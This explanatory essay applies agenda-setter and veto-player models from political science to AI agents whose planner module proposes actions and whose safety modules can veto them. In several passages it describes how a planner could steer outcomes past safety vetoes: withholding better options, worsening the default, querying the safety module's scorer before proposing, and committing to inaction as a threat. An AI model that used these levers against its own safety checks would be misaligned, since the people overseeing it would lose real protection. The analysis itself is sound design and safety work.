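# How a proposing module can steer an agent whose other modules hold vetoes

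## What does it mean for one module to propose and the others to veto?

A composite agent is a system whose behaviour results from several parts with different aims. Examples include companies, parliaments, some robots and software assistants and, on certain theories, the human mind. Such a system needs a procedure for turning those aims into one course of action. A common procedure lets one part propose actions and gives each of the others the right to veto them, so nothing goes ahead over any part's objection. Economists and political scientists have studied this arrangement since the 1970s, mostly in legislatures and referendums. In their models, the proposing part can often steer the outcome a long way, even when every other part can say no.

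### The terms, on a small example

A household robot might have three modules. A planner scores actions by how quickly and thoroughly they finish the chores, a safety module by the risk of injury, and a cost module by money and wear. One night, someone spills juice on the kitchen floor while the robot is on its charging dock. The scores below are invented, and leaving the spill alone scores zero.

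| Option | Planner | Safety module | Cost module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the spill until morning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mop the kitchen slowly with water | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Mop the kitchen quickly with water | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mop the kitchen quickly with solvent | 8 | −3 | −1 |
| Mop the whole ground floor slowly | 6 | 2 | −2 |

The planner is the *proposer*, the only module that chooses which options go to a vote. It is also called the "setter" or "agenda setter". The safety and cost modules are *members*, the parts that vote. Each has a *veto*, meaning it can stop a proposal by itself. A rule that gives every member a veto is a *unanimity rule*. If a member refuses, the robot falls back on the *default* (also called the status quo or reversion point), which here is leaving the juice on the floor.

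A member's *acceptance set* contains every option it likes at least as much as the default. The safety module's set is everything except the solvent. The cost module's set contains only leaving the spill and mopping the kitchen with water at either speed. The planner's *ideal point*, the option it likes best, is the solvent, which both members would veto. A planner that knows the scores will therefore propose quick mopping with water, its favorite among the options both members accept. Both vote yes, because each scores quick mopping 1 and the default 0.

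Both members would have preferred slow mopping, which scores 4 and 3 for them, but neither had a chance to vote for it. Their vetoes kept them from ending up worse off than under the default, but the planner chose which improvement on the default they got.

Options often lie along a scale or in a space, which gives acceptance sets a simple shape. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models groups looking for positions they can share. Each agent has an ideal point and approves a proposal that is closer to that point than the status quo is. In two dimensions, the acceptance set is a circle around the ideal point with the status quo on its edge, so the circle is larger when the status quo is further from what the agent wants. In a looser version of the model, an agent sometimes approves a proposal that is worse for it than the status quo, with a probability that shrinks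 as the proposal gets worse.

The robot's spill is a small example of the setter model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published in 1978. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) describes their model as one with complete information, in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a player who can veto it. The paper's first example is Congress sending bills to a president.

### Designs that split proposing from refusing

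In writing on AI safety, a well-known design of this kind comes from John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?*. A family of theorems in decision theory holds, roughly, that an agent which never wastes resources must act as if it maximised a utility function, a single numerical score for outcomes. Wentworth's counterexample is an agent choosing pizza. It prefers either pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. It will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, whereas an indifferent agent would make either swap for free. No ordinary utility function describes these preferences, but nobody can exploit the agent, because it never pays for a series of trades that brings it back to where it started.

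The arrangement works like a two-member committee choosing a pizza. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, and a change goes through only if it lowers neither member's score. The committee would switch from cheese to pepperoni, but not from pepperoni to mushroom, because that would lower the first member's score.

Wentworth claims that a unanimous committee can represent any consistent preferences, where "consistent" means free of cycles. The construction places each outcome as a point in a space with enough dimensions that B is higher than A on all of them exactly when the agent prefers B to A. Each dimension is then one member's utility function. Mathematicians call the smallest number of dimensions that works the order dimension, which is two in the pizza example. It is always finite when there are finitely many outcomes, but infinitely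 many outcomes may require infinitely many members. A committee can also represent preferences that depend on how the agent reached an outcome, if the history counts as part of the outcome. For example, someone might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences contain no cycle if New York reached from Washington and New York reached from Philadelphia count as different outcomes.

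Given the preferences, one can write down a committee that produces them, but this doesn't show that the agent has such members inside it. Wentworth suggests, as a hypothesis, that human behaviour approximates such a committee, and he leaves open the case of uncertain outcomes. A 2023 follow-up essay, *Why Not Subagents?*, questions whether the members would stay at odds when they could gain by striking deals in advance. A later proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down builds an agent out of two subagents that must both consent.

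Any member of the pizza committee can refuse an offer, in which case the agent keeps the pizza it already has. The essay doesn't specify who makes the offers, which arrive as trades do in a market. Suppose the shop allows only one topping and the agent starts with plain cheese. The committee will accept whichever of pepperoni or mushroom is offered first, and will then always refuse to switch to the other. Whoever controls the order of the offers therefore determines which topping the agent gets. Wentworth does not draw this conclusion, but it follows from his voting rule.

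In one hypothesis about decision-making in the mammalian brain, from work on the safety of brain-like AI, the proposer is a Thought Generator, roughly the cortex. It produces one thought at a time, and a thought can be a plan such as going to the gym. Perhaps hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors each predict one bodily or emotional consequence of that thought, for example that something sweet is coming. The Steering Subsystem, mostly hypothalamus and brainstem, combines these predictions with its own signals, such as pain and hunger, and judges whether the thought is good or bad. A good thought stays and can start to control behaviour, while a bad one is discarded and the generator produces another. In an example from the same work, a fish swimming home to its cave passes a turning that leads to a reef and thinks of going there. If that thought scores worse than the cave, the fish returns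 to its old plan and swims on.

This is only loosely a composite agent. The assessors advise, but only the Steering Subsystem can refuse, and it has no plans of its own. The generator also learns from the verdicts, so over a lifetime it comes to produce thoughts that the Steering Subsystem favours. The hypothesis explicitly rules out two agents in competition. Because the generator's aims come from its approver, it has much less to gain by steering that approver than the robot's planner has.

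Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, built something closer to a working veto. His simulated robot faces three coloured cylinders and can see only the one in front of it. Areas modelled on the motor cortex each recommend an action in response to the camera's view, and each recommendation has a salience, a number for its strength. A component modelled on the basal ganglia selects the most salient action and holds it under a veto while the robot simulates the result internally. If the robot associates the simulated view with reward, the action's salience rises, and once it crosses a threshold the veto lifts and the robot moves. If the robot associates the view with punishment, the salience falls and another action takes its place.

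In the run that Shanahan reports, a green cylinder comes into view and two areas recommend actions, "rotate right" with higher salience and "rotate left" with lower. By the eighth update cycle, simulating the right turn has called up the red cylinder, which training had linked to punishment. By the thirteenth, the salience of "rotate right" has collapsed and "rotate left" has taken over. Simulating the left turn calls up the blue cylinder, linked to reward, and the veto lifts at the twenty-second cycle.

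The veto here blocks every action by default. But the robot rehearses actions one at a time, in order of salience, and carries out the first that clears the threshold. An acceptable action with a high initial salience therefore beats a better but less salient one, and the robot never rehearses an action that no motor area recommends. Shanahan acknowledges the related weakness that the system ignores large parts of the space of possible plans.

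Engineers who build agents on language models use the same split because the model that writes a plan can be wrong, so something else should check the plan before the agent acts. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed a loop in which the language model generates a candidate plan and a bank of critics tests it. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025), a plan is valid only if all the "hard" critics, the ones that enforce strict requirements, accept it. In the travel-planning version described in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), the critics include checks on budget, room type, cuisine and transport.

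More recent designs place the approver between planning and action. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), sits between a robot's task planner and its motors, much like the household robot's safety module, and checks each sequence of actions against fixed conditions before the robot carries it out. *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering operations, places a "non-compensatory veto" at the point where commands would take effect, so strength on other criteria cannot make up for a failed check. *VReAct* (2026) requires the verdict to come from a component that did not produce the work, and a controller enforces it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) borrows openly from constitutional politics. Its cognitive agents propose actions and a separate policy engine decides on them, so no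 component can act on an error by itself.

In these systems, a refusal usually blocks an action but lets the proposer try again. In *Soteria* (2026), when an approver denies a tool call, the system clears the call, passes the reason back to the language model and lets it try again. In one recorded run, the model tried to skip a required check, the guard blocked the call and listed the actions available at that point, and the model corrected itself over the next two steps. Romer and Rosenthal's proposer, by contrast, makes one offer and cannot make another if it is refused.

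| Design | Who proposes | Who can refuse | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza committee | Unspecified | Every member | The current state continues |
| Thought Generator and Assessors | The Thought Generator | The Steering Subsystem | The earlier thought returns or a new one appears |
| Robot with internal simulation | Motor areas, in order of salience | The basal ganglia component | The robot waits and rehearses another action |
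| Language model with critics | The language model | Every hard critic | Nothing runs and the model tries again |

Only the pizza committee leaves the proposer out altogether, but descriptions of designs with a named proposer also tend to cover refusing in far more detail than proposing. The critics in the 2024 framework guarantee that any plan that passes is sound, as far as their checks go. According to the paper, though, the system can find a good plan only if the language model generates it. The framework also allows "constructive" critics, which suggest changes to a plan, so a critic can have some influence on the next proposal.

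Two designs from AI safety research deal more directly with how the agenda is set. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler describes a system in which many generative models produce varied proposals and independent critics help choose among them, so that no single planner controls the list. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* includes a component called an agenda-setting system, which helps human representatives agree on which principles and outcomes to consider.

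### Proposing and withholding

The planner in the juice example used two powers at once. It chose what the other modules voted on, and it kept slow mopping from coming to a vote. These powers have much the same effect when there is a single vote on a single matter, but they differ when there are many matters. Suppose the planner prefers the robot arm's current speed, while the safety module prefers a slower speed and so does the cost module, because the arm would wear out less. If the planner never proposes a change, the other two modules can't use their vetoes to slow the arm, because there is no proposal to refuse.

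Political scientists have argued that this second power can matter more than the first. In *Setting the Agenda*, a study of the US House of Representatives, Cox and McCubbins imagine a House in which the Democrats can stop any bill that would move policy to the right from reaching the floor. Every bill that does reach the floor passes by free vote and lands exactly at the centre of opinion in the chamber. Policy still moves only leftward, because the House never votes on changing laws that are already to the left of that centre. Cox and McCubbins add that the example overstates their theory, since even the Democrats would want to move an existing law rightward if it were far enough to the left.

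Cox and McCubbins distinguish positive rights, which push proposals forward, from negative rights, which delay or block them, and they describe a trade-off between the two. The more the partners in a coalition disagree, the more they will want to limit each other's proposal rights and strengthen everyone's vetoes, and as a result less changes. A composite agent with a sole proposer and a veto for every other part applies only half of this logic. It spreads vetoes widely but leaves one part with the entire right to propose, along with the power to withhold proposals.

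A formal right to withhold seems to be unusual among human institutions. *Gatekeeping* (Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel, 2005) surveys governmental institutions and finds that written gatekeeping rights are rare or nonexistent. It also compares a first mover who has a unilateral right to keep the status quo in force with the same actor holding an ordinary veto. The veto is the better arrangement by the standard of whether some participants could do better with none doing worse. A gatekeeper who fears what the others will do once the gate is open keeps it shut, even if everyone would welcome some other change. With a veto, the same actor can wait to see what the others produce before deciding whether to block it.

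A planner module can block an option without a written right to do so, because an option it does not generate never comes to a vote. The blocking that Cox and McCubbins describe in the House is also informal, as when a chair declines to schedule hearings. House members can in principle appeal to the floor, but they usually find it not worthwhile. Most of the modular designs above have no equivalent appeal.

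*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) describes the closest published experiment. Copies of a language model played three representatives, each told to earn as many points as possible for its group. One representative could publicly ask for a particular plan. Another, the proposer, then chose a single offer, and all three voted on it. If any of them voted no, every group received a fallback payoff.

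In one game the fallback paid the three groups 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The proposer offered one that paid 77, 33 and 71, the second representative voted no, and the fallback took effect. A fourth plan, paying 57, 47 and 50, would have left all three groups better off than the fallback and given the proposer more than the requested plan did. Anyone who looked only at the votes would blame the second representative for the failure, although it had asked for a plan that paid every group more than the fallback.

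This was typical. In 60 games under unanimity, the representative at risk of a loss always asked for a plan that benefited everybody, but the proposer put such a plan to a vote in only 6. When the proposer also saw a count of how many groups each plan would benefit, it did so in 31 of 60. The voters approved all 37 of these plans, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed the other 83.

Withholding options did not help the proposer here. With a decent fallback and a certain veto, it usually lost points by offering its favourite plan, and a proposer that worked out which plans the others would accept would have offered the 57-point plan. The experiment therefore shows that a veto cannot secure an option that is never proposed. It is weaker evidence that proposers exploit this on purpose.

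Ali's three representatives are separate negotiators, and no published work appears to apply the setter model to the modules of a single agent. Applying it this way is therefore an inference, and how well it holds depends on the agent's design. The setter model assumes that a voter compares each proposal with the default. A module that scores outcomes, like the robot's safety module, does this, but a fixed rule such as a budget limit passes or fails a plan only on the plan's own features. The proposer can still pick its favourite among the plans that satisfy the rule, but a worse default does not give it more plans to choose from.

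## How much can a proposer get with one take-it-or-leave-it offer?

In the juice example, two modules with vetoes ended up with an option that both liked less than one the planner never proposed. How far a proposer can push the outcome away from what the other modules prefer depends mostly on what happens after a refusal. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) works out this relationship for budget referendums. The simplest version has only one member, with the options arranged on a line.

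### One member on a line

Suppose the options are points on a line, such as speeds for a robot arm or amounts of money. The member's ideal point is v, and the proposer's is s, which is higher. Each cares only about how far an option is from its own ideal point, so the member dislikes a result two units too high as much as one two units too low. The proposer offers a single option, x, which takes effect if the member accepts it. If the member refuses, the default, q, takes effect.

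Since those are the only two possible results, the member accepts x if it is no further from v than q is, or |x − v| ≤ |q − v|. When q is below v, the acceptance set runs from q up to 2v − q, the point as far above v as q is below it. When q is above v, the set runs from 2v − q up to q. The proposer can work this out in advance and offers whichever point in the set is closest to s. That leaves three cases:

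- If q is below v, the outcome is 2v − q, or s if s is lower.
- If q is between v and s, the outcome is q.
- If q is above s, the outcome is s.

The table applies this to a member at 4 and a proposer at 10.

| Default | Offers the member accepts | Outcome | Member's distance from 4 under the default | Member's distance from 4 under the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5 to 13 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
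| −2 | −2 to 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 to 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | −4 to 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

A default of 2 gives the proposer 6, while a default of 0 gives it 8. As long as the default is below the member's ideal point, making it worse for the member gets the proposer more, until the proposer reaches its own ideal point at a default of −2. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, includes a textbook exercise in which raising the default lowers the outcome over a range of defaults.

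The proposer dislikes a low default too. If the default is 0, a refusal leaves the proposer 10 units from its ideal point and the member only 4 units from its own. The member might try to use this by announcing that it will refuse anything above 5. But if the proposer then offers 7.9, refusing would leave the member slightly worse off than accepting, so a proposer that knows the member's preferences has no reason to believe the announcement.

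With a default between −2 and 4, the member gains nothing from the agreement, since the outcome is as far from its ideal point as the default was. It does gain when the default is below −2, because the proposer then gets its own ideal outcome without going to the limit of what the member would accept. At a default of −5, for example, the member would accept up to 13, but the proposer stops at 10.

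Defaults from 4 to 10 don't move, because the proposer only wants to go higher and the member only wants to go lower. Political scientists call such a range a gridlock interval. What the proposer does in this range depends on small details. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) notes that if making a proposal has even a slight downside for the proposer, it won't make one. *A bridge from extensive form games to spatial models* (Lupia, 2004), a set of lecture slides, considers a voter who occasionally votes the wrong way by mistake. The proposer's best offer is then its own ideal point, though the voter would accept it only by mistake.

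The proposer never makes an offer it expects the member to refuse, except perhaps a hopeless one of this kind, so the member almost never uses its veto. Cameron and McCarty conclude that one cannot judge a veto's strength by counting how often it is used. Here the veto changes the outcome for every default between −2 and 10, because without it the proposer would take 10, yet a log of the agent's votes would show only approvals.

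The same reasoning covers a proposer that wants less change than the member does. In one of Lupia's examples, the default is 1, the member's ideal point is 7 and the proposer's is 3. The member would accept anything from 1 to 13. The proposer offers 3, and the member accepts because it prefers 3 to 1 and cannot propose 7. The proposer gets its ideal point by offering only as much change as it wants, not by threatening the member with a bad default.

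### School boards and their voters

Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that in many places a committee or bureau writes one budget with no competitor. Residents vote yes or no, and the law fixes what happens if they vote no, which might be last year's budget or no money at all. Economists in the 1970s usually expected a majority vote on spending to produce the budget that the median voter wanted, because they assumed rival candidates would compete for that voter. The median voter is the one in the middle when all voters are lined up by their preferred budgets.

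The person writing the budget is often a professional, such as a school superintendent, who may sincerely believe that more spending would be good for the community. Romer and Rosenthal therefore assumed a proposer that wants the largest budget it can get passed. They also considered a proposer with an ideal point, like the one in the model above, and found that this changes the solution only trivially. In the example, with a default of −5, a proposer that always wants a larger budget would get 13 instead of 10.

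To pass a budget, the proposer needs the votes of at least half of the voters. Suppose five voters want budgets of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 million dollars, and the budget is zero if the proposal fails. If they judge budgets by distance from their ideal, each accepts anything up to twice that ideal. A budget of 8 million wins the voters at 4, 6 and 9 million. Anything larger loses the voter at 4 million and fails, so that voter is pivotal. The proposer gets the same budget as it would facing that voter alone.

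The result doesn't depend on symmetric preferences. Romer and Rosenthal assume only that each voter's satisfaction rises up to some ideal budget and falls beyond it (single-peaked preferences). Suppose a voter approves a budget of 8 when the default is 2. Her least favorite of 0, 2 and 8 can't be 2, because her satisfaction would then have to fall and rise again. She likes 8 at least as much as 2, so she must like 2 better than 0, and she will also approve 8 when the default is 0. Cutting the default from 2 to 0 therefore loses no votes for a budget above 2 and may gain some, so the proposer can still pass any such budget that passed before and may be able to pass a larger one.

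A take-it-or-leave-it offer helps the proposer only when the default is below the median voter's ideal budget. If the default is at or above that ideal, no majority wants an increase, so the proposer can do no better than keep the default.

Romer and Rosenthal also prove a version in which the defaults differ in quality rather than size. If every voter likes one default at least as much as another, and at least one voter likes it more, the better default never leads to a larger approved budget.

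### The old bridge

The example is a highway department that proposes to replace an old bridge. Building the new bridge means demolishing the old one, and a special tax pays for it. The department wants to spend as much as possible and needs two of three votes. Romer and Rosenthal drew the voters' preferences as curves without figures, so the numbers below are invented.

Three voters score a new bridge by its price, and each gives it 10 points at the price they like best. Voter A prefers $2 million and takes off 1 point for every million above or below that. Voter B prefers $4 million and takes off 2 points per million. Voter C prefers $6 million and takes off 4 points per million. All three give the old bridge the same score, which depends on its condition.

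| Score of the old bridge | Largest budget that passes | Votes in favor | Decisive voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9 million | A and B | B |
| 4 | $7.5 million | A and C | C |
| 5 | $7 million | A and C | A |
| 7 | $5.5 million | B and C | B |
| 8 | $4 million | A and B | A |
| 9 | None | None | None |

The department can spend more when the old bridge is in worse condition. If the old bridge is a ruin that scores 0, the new one costs $9 million, although all three voters would rather spend $6 million. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition would affect whether to replace it but not which new bridge to build, since the old one disappears whichever new one is built.

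The decisive voter, whose limit the department has to respect, keeps changing. In the original example, too, the role passes back and forth among all three voters as the old bridge improves, because they differ in how sharply they react to a price other than the one they prefer. C wants the most expensive bridge but reacts most sharply, and would turn down a $9 million bridge even to get rid of a ruin. A wants the cheapest bridge but would pay up to $12 million rather than keep the ruin. Earlier theories had given the decisive role to the voters in the middle, and Romer and Rosenthal used the example to argue that this holds only for specially shaped preferences. A proposer has to know how each voter compares the whole range of options with the default, which an ideal point alone doesn't reveal.

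If the department wanted exactly $6 million, it would offer that whenever the old bridge scored 6 or less, and all three voters would approve.

Letting the department choose the proposal can produce a decision where open competition would not. When the old bridge scores 8.4, a $3.5 million bridge beats it by two votes to one, a $4 million bridge beats the $3.5 million one, and the old bridge beats the $4 million one. This loop is a majority cycle, and open competition between proposals would never settle it. The department settles it by offering $3.6 million and winning. Romer and Rosenthal count this decisiveness as an advantage of a controlled agenda, though they also call the agenda's efficiency troubling.

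### Why voters can gain from spending they never approved

Romer and Rosenthal show that a large majority of voters may be better off if the proposer can impose some taxes without their approval than if it needs their approval for every dollar.

The one-member example, with its numbers in millions of dollars for schools, shows why. If the board needs approval for everything, a failed vote leaves the schools with nothing, so the board gets 8 from a voter who wants 4. If the law instead lets the board spend 3 without a vote, a failed vote leaves the schools with 3. The voter will then refuse anything above 5, and the board gets 5. An allowance of 4 gives the voter the budget she wants. Even an allowance of 6, which the board would spend in full, gives her a budget closer to 4 than the 8 she gets with no allowance. She would do worse than with no allowance only if the allowance were above 8.

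Among the five voters described earlier, an allowance of 3 likewise brings the budget down from 8 to 5. Everyone except the voter who wanted 9 prefers this. The board could ask for 8 because voters faced closed schools if they refused, and the allowance removes that threat. The board would be better off without the allowance, even though it looks like an extra power.

Oregon had a rule of this kind. Each year, a school district could raise its 1916 base plus 6 percent growth a year without a vote. Some districts had a large 1916 base and others had almost none. Romer and Rosenthal therefore predicted that, other things being equal, the districts with more freedom to tax without a vote would have smaller budgets. Later estimates from Oregon found that the default affected spending.

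For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal doubted a reform that Congress was then considering. Zero-base budgeting would have required federal programs to justify their whole budgets from nothing every few years, to weed out waste. If most legislators could not bear to see a program close, the agency that writes the proposal could use a default of zero as a powerful threat. They were openly speculating, since agencies deal with legislative committees and not with voters. They suggested that a default above zero would control spending better in important areas.

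Applying this to a planner module is an inference from their argument. Suppose the household robot's planner needs no vote to mop the kitchen slowly with water. If the members refuse a proposal, the planner will mop slowly, because it scores slow mopping 2 and leaving the juice 0. The safety and cost modules now compare every proposal with slow mopping, which they score 4 and 3 respectively. They each score quick mopping only 1, so they refuse it and the robot mops slowly. Both modules do better than when the planner needed permission for everything.

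The gain depends heavily on which actions the planner may take without approval. If these included using the solvent, the planner would use it immediately and the safety module would be at −3. The gain also depends on the planner carrying out the permitted action after a refusal. If the planner could commit in advance to leaving the juice on the floor, it would regain its old threat and could again get quick mopping.

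A rule that nothing happens without approval protects members only to the extent that they find inaction acceptable. If a safety module ranks inaction highest, it is like the member at 4 when the default is also 4, and the planner can't get its approval for anything else. But if the robot has to keep a patient's medicine cold, or is already halfway across a road, the safety module may rank doing nothing among the worst options. The planner can then get approval for almost anything slightly better.

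### What the result assumes

Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. The proposer makes a single offer, knows what each voter will accept, and does not control the default. The voters can judge the offer for themselves, and they approve anything at least as good as the default. The following sections test these premises. Limiting the model to one dimension is less restrictive, because Cameron and McCarty expect most of the simple predictions to hold in more dimensions, provided each side acts as a single player.

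If preferences are known, a proposer who can try again after each veto makes the same offer as one who can't, according to a proof by Primo that Cameron and McCarty report. In the last round, the member gets no more from the offer than from the default. The member can foresee this one round earlier, so it gains nothing by holding out then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The result also holds when there is no last round, and for almost any degree of patience on either side. A planner that may resubmit a plan after a refusal, as many current language-model agent systems allow, would therefore do no better or worse than one with a single chance.

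The result changes when the proposer is uncertain about turnout. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) lets the proposer hold several elections without knowing who will vote. As Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982) summarize the model in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, each citizen votes with a fixed probability that the proposer knows, and voters ignore the possibility of a second vote. The proposer's best plan is then a series of proposals, each lower than the last. A high budget might pass if the people who want high spending happen to vote, and if it fails, the proposer can try a lower one in another election. Voters therefore reject some proposals in this model, which they don't do in the basic one.

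Of the model's assumptions, the proposer's knowledge of what members will accept hurts them most. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) gives an example in which the default is 0 and the proposer knows the member's ideal point. A proposer that wants a high enough outcome then offers exactly twice the ideal point, which leaves the member no better off than under the default. That is the lowest payoff the member can get, so it has a reason to keep its ideal point private. A software module often can't keep its ideal point private. If the planner can run the safety module's scoring function on as many draft plans as it likes before proposing one, it has nearly full knowledge of what the module will accept.

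Knowing the scores isn't enough if the proposer doesn't use them, as happened in Ali's bargaining experiment.

*The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) shows that a member who can't evaluate a proposal has reason to wonder why the proposer picked it, and may rationally refuse an offer that would benefit both sides.

The model also assumes that nobody refuses an acceptable offer. At a default of 0, the offer of 8 leaves the member exactly as well off as refusing would, and the model has the member accept. Romer and Rosenthal call this tie-breaking rule arbitrary and unimportant, which is fair, because a proposer could offer 7.99 instead. A bigger problem is that people often refuse offers that are clearly better than nothing. Osborne describes the first experiment on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses.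 The players were 42 economics students in Cologne, who played it twice, a week apart. Standard theory predicts that the proposer will keep almost everything. Proposers asked for 65 percent on average the first time and 69 percent the second, and responders refused almost a fifth of the offers, including one of 3 marks out of 7.

One explanation Osborne discusses for these refusals is that people care about fairness as well as money. Another is that they apply habits from everyday life, where a reputation for turning down stingy offers is useful. The setter model differs from the ultimatum game in that the two sides disagree only about the options between their ideal points. In the example, both prefer 10 to 12. But the member at 4 who is offered 8 is in much the same position as a student offered a token share, and a person in that position might well refuse. A module that only compares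 two scores would accept, unless its designers gave it a rule for refusing lopsided offers.

In the referendums that Romer and Rosenthal studied, the law set the default and the school board couldn't change it. A robot's planner can often affect the default, because what happens after a refusal depends on what the planner has already done.

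## What happens when several members must all agree?

When several members each hold a veto, a proposal passes only if it lies in every member's acceptance set, meaning that each of them likes it at least as much as the default. The proposer picks its favorite option from the overlap of these sets, as it would from a single set if only one member held a veto.

### Two members on a line

Suppose a member with an ideal point of 6 joins the member at 4 from the previous section, while the proposer stays at 10. Each still judges an option only by its distance from its own ideal point. If the default is 0, the member at 4 accepts anything from 0 to 8, and the member at 6 accepts anything from 0 to 12. The proposer therefore offers 8, the option closest to 10 that both accept. If the member at 6 were the only voter, the proposer would get its ideal point of 10.

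| Default | Member at 4 accepts | Member at 6 accepts | Overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3 to 11 | −3 to 15 | −3 to 11 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 | 2 to 10 | 2 to 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 only | 4 to 8 | 4 only | 4 |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 only | 5 |
| 8 | 0 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 4 to 8 | 8 |
| 12 | −4 to 12 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 | 10 |

At every default between −2 and 4, including 0, the member at 4 binds, meaning that its limit decides the outcome, because it stops accepting sooner than the member at 6. The outcomes in the table are what the proposer would get if the member at 4 voted alone, so the veto of the member at 6 changes nothing.

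The member at 6 still benefits from its stricter colleague. With a default of 0, the outcome is 2 units from this member's ideal point, compared with 4 units if it voted alone. With a default of 2, it gets exactly what it wants. But neither member can choose which acceptable option wins. When the outcome is 8, both would have preferred anything between 4 and 8, but the proposer never puts such an option to a vote.

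The member whose veto limits the proposer isn't always the one whose ideal point is furthest from the proposer's. In the bridge example from the previous section, the highway department could get $9 million with two of three votes when the old bridge was a ruin. If it needed all three votes, it could still get $8.5 million, and the limit would come from voter C, who wants the most expensive bridge. When the old bridge scores 7, no price suits all three voters, so it stays.

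### The gridlock interval

With both members voting, the gridlock interval, the range of defaults that stay in place, still runs from 4 to 10. Between 6 and 10, the proposer keeps the default, as it did when it faced one member. Between 4 and 6, one member wants to go lower and the other wants to go higher, so one of them would veto any change. When preferences depend only on distance from an ideal point, the interval runs from the lowest ideal point to the highest, including the proposer's. A third member at 14 would extend the interval to 14, because that member would veto a move from 12 to 10.

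*Revolving Gridlock*, a study of US policymaking from the Carter to the Clinton presidency, applies the same idea to Congress. Ending a filibuster, in which senators hold up a bill by prolonging debate, takes 60 of the 100 senators, and overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If senators are ranked from most liberal to most conservative and the president is conservative, no policy between the positions of the 41st and 67th senators can change.

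The federal minimum wage spent most of the 1980s in this range. A 1977 law had raised it in steps to $3.35 an hour by 1981. Liberal senators could filibuster any cut, and President Reagan could veto any increase. Meanwhile, inflation reduced what $3.35 could buy, until even many legislators who had been content with the wage thought it was too low. The gridlock ended in 1989, under a Republican president. Preferences hadn't needed to change much, because inflation had moved the default out of the range.

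According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on this kind of model, policy often swings dramatically when it does move. The two-member example shows why. The proposer can get only 5 from a default of 3, which is just outside the interval, but it can get 8 from a default of 0.

### Do more vetoes weaken the proposer?

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a theory of political systems on the overlap. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) defines a veto player as any person or body whose agreement a change requires, and the "winset" of the status quo as the set of options that can replace it. Adding a veto player either shrinks that set or leaves it unchanged. In the example with a default of 0, a third member at 1 would accept only 0 to 2, which cuts the outcome from 8 to 2. A member at −1 would accept nothing above 0, so the proposer could get no increase.

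Tsebelis illustrates this with the European Union. Until the late 1980s, national governments in the Council of Ministers had to agree unanimously, so each was a veto player. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of pieces of legislation followed, and the single market was complete within five years. This is one case, and governments that agreed to give up their vetoes presumably also wanted more legislation.

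An extra veto has no effect if its holder is "absorbed". Tsebelis shows that this happens whenever the new veto player's ideal point lies inside the smallest convex shape containing the existing players' ideal points. Suppose all the existing players prefer some option X to the default. Their ideal points are then all on X's side of a boundary drawn halfway between X and the default, at a right angle to the line joining them. The new player's ideal point lies among theirs, so it is on that side too. The new player therefore also prefers X and won't veto it.

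The member at 6 is absorbed in this way because it lies between 4 and 10. The proposer counts as a veto player because it won't offer anything it likes less than the default. By the same reasoning, adding a second safety module to an agent gives no extra protection if the new module's preferences lie between those of the planner and the existing safety module. The new module would help only if the existing, stricter one sometimes failed.

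Tsebelis gives the example of the French president, whose veto matters little when the parliamentary majority is from the same camp. When President Mitterrand faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, so the majority had to introduce the same measures as ordinary laws.

Disagreement among the members also shrinks the overlap, even if their number stays the same. Suppose a robot's modules must agree on how fast it cleans and how much hot water it uses, and the default is (0, 0). The planner's ideal point is (6, 6), far above the default on both. In the first row of the table, the safety module's ideal point has more speed but the default amount of water, and the cost module's has more water but the default speed. In the later rows, these two modules' ideal points are farther apart.

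| Safety module's ideal point | Cost module's ideal point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| (3, −1) | (−1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | (1, 1) |
| (3, −3) | (−3, 3) | (0, 0) |

By the last row, each module is further from the default than it was at the start, and yet nothing can pass.

Tsebelis (2002) concludes in *Veto Players* that agenda-setting power is inversely related to policy stability. The fewer options that can replace the status quo, the less it matters who chooses among them, and if none can, controlling the agenda has no effect.

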